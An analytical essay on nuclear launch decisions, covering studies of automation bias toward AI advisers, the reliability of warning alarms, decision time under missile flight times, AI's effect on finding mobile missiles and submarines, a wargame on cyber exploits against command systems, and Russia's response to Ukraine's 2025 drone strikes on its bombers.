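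Across all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% (20 of 516) and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following its advice and members of the public had an 18.2% chance. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases if the adviser had extensive training and in 4.6% if it did not, with little difference between AI and human advisers. The public did not distinguish between advisers with and without extensive training.

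Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms. But these figures probably don't measure aversion. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so a rate of 44% of all trials would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept their answer, even those who were already right. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Cadets had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, so fewer cadets would have needed correcting, and the similar totals could hide a real difference in aversion.

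The result on wrong advice is more solid, but the reason for it is uncertain. The researchers suspect that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, explains it. The cadets did know more about AI, with 33 of the 236 answering both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey. But the gap remained when the researchers controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these had a detectable effect. So AI knowledge, at least as the survey measured it, doesn't explain the cadets' advantage. The advantage could come from other military training, from the kind of person who chooses West Point, or from taking a test for an instructor rather than a pollster. Timing could also matter, because the public took the survey in 2022, and by 2025 many more people had seen a chatbot make a mistake.

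Both experiments most closely resemble the work of a duty officer who classifies a signal, but the resemblance is limited. They are even less like a president's decision about how to reply. The participants identified conventional aircraft, worked alone and had nothing at stake. The cadets were volunteers aged about 22 who had never commanded anyone. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants always got advice before they could revise an answer.

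### When the machine has always been right

One small study does use a nuclear decision, but it is informal work, an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In it, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned what North Korea had done.

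Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao controlled its contents. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI reported a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier round.

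The groups were so small that a handful of different choices would have changed the results noticeably. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. No group received the same advice from a human, and Tao acknowledges that a credible human adviser might have swayed people just as much. Participants also had some reason to trust an adviser that had been right four times in a row.

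Tao suggests that a simulated failure during training could protect officers against automation bias, but the experiment cannot quite show this. People who had seen the AI fail were no more likely to launch than people without an AI, which was the right response because the AI was wrong again. But the experiment included no crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. It is therefore unclear whether these participants learned to check the AI's advice or just stopped listening to it, in which case they would also ignore a true warning.

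The wider literature also supports the view that people become less vigilant when machines are reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort and almost never finds an error when the machine is nearly always right, so after a few hundred fruitless checks most people would check less carefully.

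Better software can therefore let more mistakes through. Suppose a program misjudges one case in 100, and officers who are used to its mistakes catch 99% of them. One mistake gets through in every 10,000 cases. An improved program misjudges only one case in 1,000, but its officers have relaxed and catch only half of its mistakes, so one gets through in every 2,000 cases. The improved program is safer overall only if the officers still catch more than 90% of its mistakes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for a missile warning centre. But warning officers might have years to get used to a system, whereas Tao's participants had only four rounds.

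### How much to believe an alarm

One can calculate how much trust an alarm deserves, at least for an imaginary sensor. Suppose the sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000, or about once every fourteen months. Many people would conclude that an alarm from it is almost certainly real.

Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour of quiet times is one in a million, or about one attack every 114 years. Over 100 million such hours there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

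If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack in that hour to one in a thousand, there would be 1,000 attacks over a million such hours. The same sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 100 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real would be 990 in 1,090, or about 91%.

Cutting a sensor's false alarms tenfold raises the chance that an alarm in quiet times is real to only about 9%. The table gives this chance for sensors with different false alarm rates.

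| Chance of attack in that hour | False alarm in 1 hour out of 1,000 | 1 out of 10,000 | 1 out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (calm) | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| One in a thousand (severe crisis) | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war shows the same effect. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements that year, which fits two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so these rare mistakes made up nearly a fifth of the engagements.

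In calm times, an officer is right to doubt an alarm, even from an excellent system. This doubt is not algorithm aversion, whereas believing the alarm because the sensor is "99% accurate" would be automation bias. The officers who rejected the false alarms of the Cold War mostly had the advantage of deciding in calm times.

In a crisis, the same alarm deserves to be taken very seriously, and officers used to doubting alarms could dismiss a real one. They learn what alarms mean in years when every alarm is false, so their experience prepares them badly for a time when one might be real. But even if the alarm were 91% likely to be real, a president who launched in response would have about a one in eleven chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

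The 91% is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends on two numbers that nobody knows in a crisis. The first is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which is a guess about the enemy's intentions. If the true figure is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 50%. The second is the rate of false alarms. Engineers can measure it in peacetime, but a war brings conventional missile launches, jamming and perhaps cyber attacks. If these make false alarms ten times as frequent, the chance that the alarm is real again falls to about 50%. If both numbers are off by this much, it falls to 9%.

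Errors in AI-assisted intelligence would raise or lower the first of these numbers, even if the sensor itself uses no AI. If software already includes political tension in its assessment, an officer who doesn't know this may also raise the figure again because the situation is tense, counting the same evidence twice.

Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more than improving the first. Suppose a radar is as good as the imaginary sensor and fails independently of it. If both sound the alarm in quiet times, the chance of a real attack rises from 1% with the sensor alone to about 99%. If the sensor sounds the alarm in a severe crisis but the radar detects nothing, the chance drops from 91% to about 9%, provided any missiles have had time to come into the radar's view.

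## What does less time do to the decision?

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's alarm can turn a very doubtful warning into a nearly certain one, but any missiles get closer in the meantime. How long a leader can wait depends mostly on where the missiles were launched.

A Russian intercontinental missile takes a little under 30 minutes to reach the United States. Infrared satellites detect it about one minute after launch, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. American silo missiles also need time to get away before the warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles, which the United States still relies on, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The launch crew's part took less than five minutes, according to the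 National Park Service, which looks after a former launch control centre. Subtracting the one minute for detection and the seven for launch from 30 leaves about 22 minutes to assess the warning, get advisers on the line, brief the president and decide.

Outsiders disagree about the president's share of this time. A timeline by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the president two or three minutes at best. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have ten at most. If both start from the same 22 minutes, NTI's estimate leaves about 20 for staff work and Blair's about 12. Andrew Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allowed 18 to 28 minutes for the command system and the president together. His lower figure assumes that submarines also have to launch before the warheads land, which they don't. Chambers and colleagues,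 who wrote a classified annex to their study for Congress, say publicly only that the president would have "a limited number of minutes".

Checking the warning takes much of the available time. According to Chambers and colleagues, officers need a second kind of sensor, such as radar, to confirm what the satellites report. American planners designed the original radar chain in Greenland, Alaska and Britain to give about fifteen minutes' warning. A president who waited for the radars would have about eight minutes left for the briefing and the decision.

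### Shorter flights

Over distances up to about 2,000 kilometres, a ballistic missile's flight time is roughly the square root of 2*d*/*g*, where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a missile launched from a submarine 2,000 kilometres from its target, that is nearly eleven minutes, and the engine burn and the curve of the Earth add about one more. A missile would take about seven minutes, including the burn, to fly the roughly 690 kilometres between Islamabad and Delhi. A missile on a flatter path would arrive sooner.

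The table applies the American figures for detection and launch to all three cases.

| Attack | Flight time | Detection | Getting silo missiles away | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to the United States | 30 min | 1 min | 7 min | 22 min |
| Submarine 2,000 km away | 12 min | 1 min | 7 min | 4 min |
| Islamabad to Delhi | 7 min | 1 min | 7 min | none |

Four minutes would hardly be enough to get the right people onto a call. A submarine closer to the coast could hit Washington even sooner, and Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Strategic Air Command was already worried about submarines in the 1960s. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 command history called firing on warning the best military answer to submarine missiles aimed at the silos. This was the command's fastest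 response, and such an attack left the least time to check whether the warning was true.

India and Pakistan would have less time to decide than the table suggests, because neither is known to have satellites that detect launches. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The Pakistani military said the missile crashed after less than four minutes in the country's airspace. Pakistan did not fire back, but its leaders could not have met to discuss a response in that time.

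### Who can wait

These deadlines matter only to a government that wants to launch weapons before it loses them. If an American president let the 22 minutes pass and the attack was real, the country could lose about 400 silo missiles. It would still have its submarines at sea, which carry more warheads than the silo missiles do. Chambers and colleagues note that the United States has moved a growing share of its deployed force onto submarines and cut its silo missiles to one warhead each, which makes them less tempting targets.

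France, like Britain, can wait because most of its warheads are for submarines. Russia keeps much more of its force on land, some of it on mobile launchers, so a Russian president would probably lose more by waiting. China has been building silos and warning satellites, which give its leaders a deadline that its older policy avoided. India's doctrine promises nuclear retaliation only after an attack, and its geography would force it to wait anyway. Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, but it cannot count on launching them in the few minutes after a warning. India and Pakistan both depend on some of their weapons, and somebody with authority to use them, surviving the first strike.

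A leader can still feel unable to wait, which is called use-or-lose pressure. Waiting can also be a mistake in the slower decisions. Chambers and colleagues warn that a president may still be unsure when the chance to prevent further strikes has passed.

### Hypersonic missiles

A hypersonic glide vehicle does not necessarily arrive sooner than a ballistic warhead. Ballistic warheads cross oceans at about seven kilometres per second, while air resistance slows a glider throughout its flight. Satellites detect both launches equally early, so a president who acted on satellite warning alone would have about as much time to decide in either case.

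Radar detects a glider late because the glider flies low and stays below the horizon for longer. An intercontinental warhead climbs to about 1,200 kilometres, where a powerful radar could in principle detect it from more than 3,000 kilometres away. A glider at an altitude of 40 kilometres comes over the horizon only about 700 kilometres from the radar. At three kilometres per second, it would cover that distance in about four minutes, but the silo missiles need seven minutes to get away. The president would therefore have to decide whether to launch the silo missiles before the radar could confirm the attack, unless other sensors tracked the glider. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues thought such tracking was many years off. The United States has since put prototype satellites for it into orbit.

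Because the glider can also turn, officers would know an attack was coming but not whether it threatened the nuclear forces. Russia has deployed only a few intercontinental gliders, far too few to destroy 400 silos, so a president facing gliders alone would have little reason to rush to launch the silo missiles. A glider aimed at the president would be more worrying.

Slow missiles can leave leaders less time to decide than fast ones. An ordinary cruise missile takes about an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, but if nobody detects it, there is no warning. Global Zero's timeline of a Russian attack includes stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines. The United States had a radar system, JLENS, that could give some warning of such missiles, but suspended it in 2015.

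### Judgment in a hurry

In experiments by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson (1988), people under moderate time pressure mainly worked faster. Under severe pressure they also ignored more of the information and switched to simpler rules, such as comparing the options on whatever mattered most. This was often sensible, because a simple rule may work better than a careful method that people have to abandon halfway. In a nuclear alert, though, people might ignore the information that would give them reason to doubt the alarm.

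Stress can shorten deliberation even without a deadline. Giora Keinan (1987) gave 101 students decision problems on a computer, with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the alternatives, and they searched less systematically. Solving puzzles under the threat of a shock is very different from making decisions under the threat of a nuclear attack, but if stress has the same effect on leaders, they may not use all the time they have.

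Experience can help people decide quickly. Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a response that had worked before and checked whether it would work again. Commanders learn to do this by fighting many fires and seeing the results. No president has seen a nuclear attack, and the advisers may know little more. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to join the discussion had had very little exposure to the procedure. Cabinet members mostly don't rehearse it, though duty officers do so constantly.

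*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence*, an April 2026 paper that has not been peer-reviewed, turns these ideas into a formal model. In the model, errors of perception grow with stress, bias and fear of loss and shrink with decision time, and deterrence becomes unstable above a critical level of error. The model assumes that more time reduces error, so it can't be evidence for that effect.

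A longer meeting would not solve every problem. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf, quoted by the Deccan Herald, thinks the order in which people speak matters, because a president who opens with an opinion can sway the advice that follows. Asking the advisers to speak first would take no extra time.

### President for fifteen minutes

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt tried to observe decisions under more realistic conditions by building a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card with the president's codes. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. Their seminar abstract describes one experiment and two controlled observations.

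*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, an article reposted by the British anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND, describes a virtual reality simulation in which the participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the way to a secure room, and a 15-minute countdown begins. The voice of Strategic Command warns that if the clock reaches zero "we will lose our entire ICBM force", meaning the silo missiles. The officers recommend three attack options, the smallest of which would cause an estimated 5 to 15 million casualties. The participant can also decline to attack. The simulation ends as a military aide displays the launch codes.

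Most participants chose one of the three attacks, but sources differ on how many. Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond", according to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021), a press report reposted by a society for research on virtual reality. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of a later interview with Weiner, says two-thirds launched. The difference may be because Kütt was speaking while the study was still under way. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited records of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, set for release in December 2025, which could settle the question.

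Weiner said that participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty. She said they fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and talked about protecting the missiles rather than people's survival. But they had just learned in the simulation that they were about to lose the missiles, and had been given far less information about anything else. A real briefing might have the same emphasis.

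Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president facing an incoming strike might well not behave as rationally as American policy assumes. The participants' decisions to launch are weak evidence of irrationality, since some people sincerely believe that a country should retaliate. They are also weak evidence about the effect of time pressure, because the figures above don't compare these participants with others who had an hour to think during the same crisis.

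The options people were given may have mattered as much as the time they had. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was on the list. Some of them would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths. They could have refused without the prompt, but it didn't occur to them or they didn't think it was allowed.

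The makers also had views on nuclear policy that may have influenced the simulation's design. Global Zero, which helped design and fund the project, wants to end launch on warning and scrap the silo missiles. Weiner said in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that she hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of current policy as well as to study behaviour. Supporters of the silo missiles might have had an adviser mention the submarines. The participants' inexperience is a smaller problem than it looks, because a new president's advisers might be almost as unprepared.

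### Does AI give leaders more time?

If software could assess an alarm in one minute instead of the four that officers need, the president could gain three minutes. That would at least double NTI's estimate of the president's time but raise Blair's by less than a third. Chambers and colleagues expected some benefit of this kind from decision-support tools. They noted that in the shortest crises a president would be briefed by voice or video call, without the visual aids that forecasters provide for a hurricane. The Air Force was leading work on such a tool, but nobody has published a test of whether it gives a president more time or a better understanding.

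The evidence that AI speeds up military staffs is stronger, because American forces found targets much faster with it in the Iran war. But much of the 22 minutes is not spent on analysis. Software cannot make a warhead come over a radar's horizon sooner or wake the secretary of defense. Even instant analysis could free no more than four minutes in the submarine case. If the software saved time by replacing the officers' own checks, the president would gain minutes but lose the step that has caught false alarms.

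The Minuteman missile offers some evidence that leaders may not keep the time a new technology saves. America's first long-range missiles needed about 15 minutes of fuelling before launch, but Minuteman burns solid fuel and can fire almost at once. In principle, this gave presidents more time to think, but it also made it practical to launch after a warning and before the warheads landed. A president with slower missiles would have had little choice but to wait. The National Security Archive's documents show that the option of launching on warning entered the war plan and official policy under Carter and Reagan, despite critics inside the government. This is only one case, and fear of Soviet missiles contributed as much to the change as solid fuel did.

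The other worry is that the enemy will speed up too. Admiral Correll's warning that AI may shorten the time for decisions is a forecast, and it applies less to a missile alert than to the days before one, because software doesn't make missiles fly faster. But an enemy that found targets and planned strikes in an hour instead of a day could leave a government much less time to answer a limited strike or to negotiate.

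AI could also save the most time in those days before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of an enemy's preparations, partly because the American teams that once followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces have declined since the Cold War. Software that noticed unusual activity six hours before a launch would give a president far more time than software that made the alert three minutes faster. It would also raise false alarms, since real preparations are so rare, and a government that reacted to one by putting its own forces on alert could put the enemy under the same time pressure. Weiner, in her interview with Riles, argued that AI won't solve the nuclear decision problem. Her simulation could test part of that claim by giving some participants an AI's assessment and three more minutes, and others only the three minutes.

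## How do leaders react when they fear losing their nuclear forces?

A leader who trusts that enough weapons would survive an attack can wait to find out whether a doubtful warning is real. Waiting is much harder if the enemy may be able to find the weapons, destroy them or cut them off from orders. This creates "use-or-lose" pressure to fire early, but a leader can also respond by dispersing the weapons, authorizing more people to launch them, or building more.

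Firing early is the most dangerous response and the hardest to justify. Thomas Schelling explained the logic behind it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a leader rates the harm from an enemy first strike at 100 and the harm from a war that the leader starts at 80, because striking first would destroy some of the enemy's weapons. Starting the war brings a certain harm of 80, while waiting brings a harm of 100 only if the enemy attacks, so it makes sense to wait unless the chance of an attack is above 80%. That chance is higher if the leader's own weapons are poorly defended, because an enemy who could destroy them has more reason to try. The enemy may also suspect that the leader is making this calculation, which gives it another reason to strike first.

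The pressure can also build slowly. In a long conventional war, bombing might destroy a few launchers every week, and a leader who was counting on the threat of a limited nuclear strike would see that threat weaken.

Dispersing weapons makes them harder to destroy, but the other side may see it as preparation for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States sent bombers to civilian airports and, on 24 October 1962, raised its alert to DEFCON 2, which *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) describes as the only time it has done so. A government may disperse its forces purely out of caution and still send a strong nuclear message, according to *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a study from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

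Delegating launch authority, as Eisenhower did, protects the ability to retaliate but lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. Building more weapons is the slowest response and the least dangerous during a crisis, but rivals usually notice and build more of their own.

### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is *p*¹⁰⁰.

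If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37%. An attacker who can destroy nine launchers in ten is still almost certain to face retaliation, and most of the danger to the defender comes from the last few percentage points of the attacker's success rate.

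This is reassuring only if the launchers succeed or fail independently. Suppose all of them receive their orders through one command centre, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker can disable it. The average number of launchers that can retaliate falls only from 10 to 9.5, but the chance that none can retaliate rises from 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 20. Schneider (2026) argues more generally that a highly centralised command node makes a network more efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

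The defender's uncertainty about the attacker's technology has a similar effect. Suppose the attacker has a new tracking system that is equally likely to work well, making *p* 0.99 for every launcher, or poorly, making it 0.81. The average is still 0.9 and ten launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none does is about 18%.

| Assumption | Average number able to retaliate | Chance that none can |
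|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9, independent | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| *p* = 0.99, independent | 1 | 37% |
| *p* = 0.9, plus a 5% chance that one failure silences all | 9.5 | 5% |
| *p* is 0.81 or 0.99 for all, equally likely | 10 | 18% |

Even if both sides accept the estimate in the last row, the 18% chance of losing everything might terrify the defender, while the 82% chance of retaliation ought to deter the attacker. This is one way a government can feel compelled to disperse or build up its forces although no rival would seriously consider attacking them.

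### Can an enemy find the weapons?

Governments protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities is called counterforce. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and that a revolution in remote sensing has done the same to concealment. Lieber and Press calculated that an American submarine missile had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. Few people dispute that weapons have become more accurate. People disagree more about how well nuclear forces can still be hidden, and AI has intensified that disagreement.

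In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who have both worked as policy analysts, Winter-Levy thought there was a fairly strong case that AI could help an attacker find missiles on trucks. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and software that sorts them could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. Lalwani described countermeasures that don't require advanced AI. A defender can hide launchers under bridges and in tunnels, move them at night or under cloud, mix them with decoys, and put netting over roads. It can also drive them faster. A launcher moving twice as fast can get twice as far from its last known position in the same time, which makes the area to search four times as large.

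A large country has more room to disperse its mobile launchers than a small one. Lieber and Press use North Korea, which has few launchers and a limited road network, as their worked example, and their argument is more convincing there than for Russia or China.

Submarines are harder to find, because radar does not penetrate seawater and modern submarines are very quiet. Some have collided because neither crew detected the other. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, nevertheless wrote in September 2025 that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". DW described a Chinese team that hopes to link AI with drone swarms, ships and underwater robots in a detection network that learns as submarines change their tactics. The team has not shown that such a network would work across an ocean.

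Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives two reasons to expect missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Algorithms can extract only so much from data full of background noise, jamming and decoys. Sensors are also easier to install and maintain close to home than in distant seas, so the technology that might threaten submarines will probably help protect them first. This home advantage matters most for Russia and China. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, but Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and tend to stay in defended waters near their coasts, called bastions.

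Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar data improves submarine detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Edward Geist goes further and expects AI to help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI may be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception.

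These optimistic forecasts assume that no country will get far ahead. Stefanick, for example, expects the United States, Russia and China to improve their sensors roughly in parallel. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, considers what might happen if one country did get far ahead. Lalwani also accepted that a very sudden advance in AI could change the forecast. But a country that fell behind would still have its netting, decoys and older weapons. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib noted in Lawfare in March 2025 that nuclear weapons and their missiles can work with technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s. They expect states that fear losing their deterrent to adopt risky strategies to keep it, which could be dangerous even if the fear were mistaken.

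The critics of Lieber and Press have the better evidence on submarines. For mobile missiles, the answer depends on the country and how much it spends on hiding them. An attacker could not be sure of success in either case, because nobody can rehearse a strike on all of a rival's launchers and submarines. Lalwani asked whether a president told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty would accept this without question. Most presidents probably wouldn't, but officials have often been overconfident about new weapons, so it would be unwise to count on that.

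### A wargame about a weak command system

One large experiment has tested how people react when they think an enemy might cut off their nuclear forces. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Harvard, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, 56% were professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, 27% had worked in government, and about 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

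Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first crisis, a neighbour with identical forces stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, more violent crisis, the neighbour invaded and was said to be considering a nuclear first strike. The teams discussed what to do, chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote out their plan. Afterwards each player filled in a survey. There was no opposing team, so all teams faced the same events regardless of what they did.

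The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a secret means of disabling the neighbour's nuclear command system. They told some teams of a weakness, meaning that the neighbour could disable theirs in the same way. Others got both or neither. The researchers described the exploit and the weakness in almost identical words, as having a high probability of success for an unknown length of time. If use-or-lose pressure worked as the theory predicts, teams with only the weakness should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons.

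| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | none given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none given | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and no team without an exploit used them at all. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% said after the first crisis that the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work, and one questioned whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

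The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to disarm the neighbour. Of these, 39 relied on a cyber attack against its command system, and 19 of the 39 combined it with conventional attacks. Players often described the exploit as covert and less likely to escalate the war. More than 30% of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that teams' confidence in their own attack was more dangerous than their fear of being attacked.

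With roughly 29 teams in each group, the gap between 41% and 28% in the first crisis is about four teams, which could easily be chance. The difference between 21% and 11% is about three teams, so it is also weak evidence. The finding about nuclear use is stronger. Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, this would happen about once in 500 games of this size.

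To work around the weakness, many of the teams that had it delegated launch authority to lower commanders or wanted to automate retaliation. One team planned to order its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour so. Under that order, a computer fault that looked enough like an attack could have started a nuclear war. Fear of losing control over their weapons led these players to weaken that control, but not to fire the weapons.

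The game tested only part of the use-or-lose idea. The weakness could have cut the forces off for a while, but nobody threatened to destroy them, so a team that waited might have regained control of its weapons. A leader who expected to lose them for good might feel more pressure to use them. The researchers also made the exploit much more powerful than a real one would probably be, to be sure of detecting any effect. The game lasted about three hours and involved an imaginary country. The players were more experienced than the cadets and survey respondents in most of this literature, but only a minority had ever worked for a government.

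### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

A government can also fear losing its nuclear forces even when its enemy is not trying to attack them. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that this can happen when nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, meaning that they share equipment, sit close together or look alike from a distance. American early-warning satellites, for instance, can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy would have a good reason to disable them in a conventional war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so an attack on conventional DF-26 launchers might destroy nuclear ones.

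Acton described three ways such attacks could lead to nuclear use. A government that lost a satellite might think its enemy was preparing a nuclear strike, and respond to that. It might expect to soon be unable to see incoming missiles or find enemy launchers, and so to lose its chance to limit the damage in a nuclear war. Or it might fear for the survival of its own forces, which brings back use-or-lose pressure. In each case the attacker might have meant only to win a conventional battle. Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent through actions not meant to have that effect.

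Conventional and nuclear forces are also entangled at sea. During the Cold War the United States openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their bastions from the start of a conventional war. Stefanick says American public strategy no longer emphasises this, but ordinary naval operations near the bastions could still threaten the missile submarines there. An American captain hunting a Chinese attack submarine may be close to one that carries nuclear missiles. Stefanick cites a recommendation that American leaders consider limiting such hunts, even if this somewhat weakens their conventional campaign.

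The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. Russia's published policy similarly lists attacks on state or military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Chinese specialists seem to have worried less about such attacks leading to nuclear escalation. Tong Zhao and Li Bin called their chapter in a 2017 Carnegie volume "The Underappreciated Risks of Entanglement". A government that underestimates this risk may be more likely to carry out an attack that causes escalation.

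Ukraine provided a small test of Acton's argument in May 2024, when its drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. An American official told The Washington Post that Washington was concerned because the radar warned of ballistic missiles and had not been supporting the war. Ukraine gave a different account of what the radar could see. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But damage to one radar is far less serious than the loss of a warning system during a war with the United States, and the evidence for Acton's argument is still mostly logic and official documents.

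### The strikes on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones to attack several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. The targets included Tu-95s, long-range bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles and that Russia was using to fire conventional ones at Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95, so it cannot easily replace any it loses.

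On paper, Ukraine's attack came close to those that Russia's policy warns about. It destroyed part of Russia's long-range nuclear force with weapons that bypassed Russia's warning systems. Keith Kellogg, Donald Trump's envoy for the war, said that attacking part of a country's nuclear triad raised the risk because nobody could know how the other side would react.

Russian officials played down the strikes on the aircraft. The Defence Ministry called them a terrorist attack and reported that some aircraft had caught fire. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the aircraft were damaged and that Russia would repair them. Trump said Vladimir Putin had told him very strongly that Russia would have to respond. Pro-war bloggers were much angrier. One called the attack Russia's Pearl Harbor, and some demanded a nuclear response.

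Russia responded with conventional weapons. Over the following week it fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine, and the Defence Ministry described some of these attacks as retaliation. Analysts of satellite images reported that Russia had moved bombers to more remote bases. Of the four responses described above, outsiders saw only this dispersal. Russia announced no change in the alert level of its nuclear forces.

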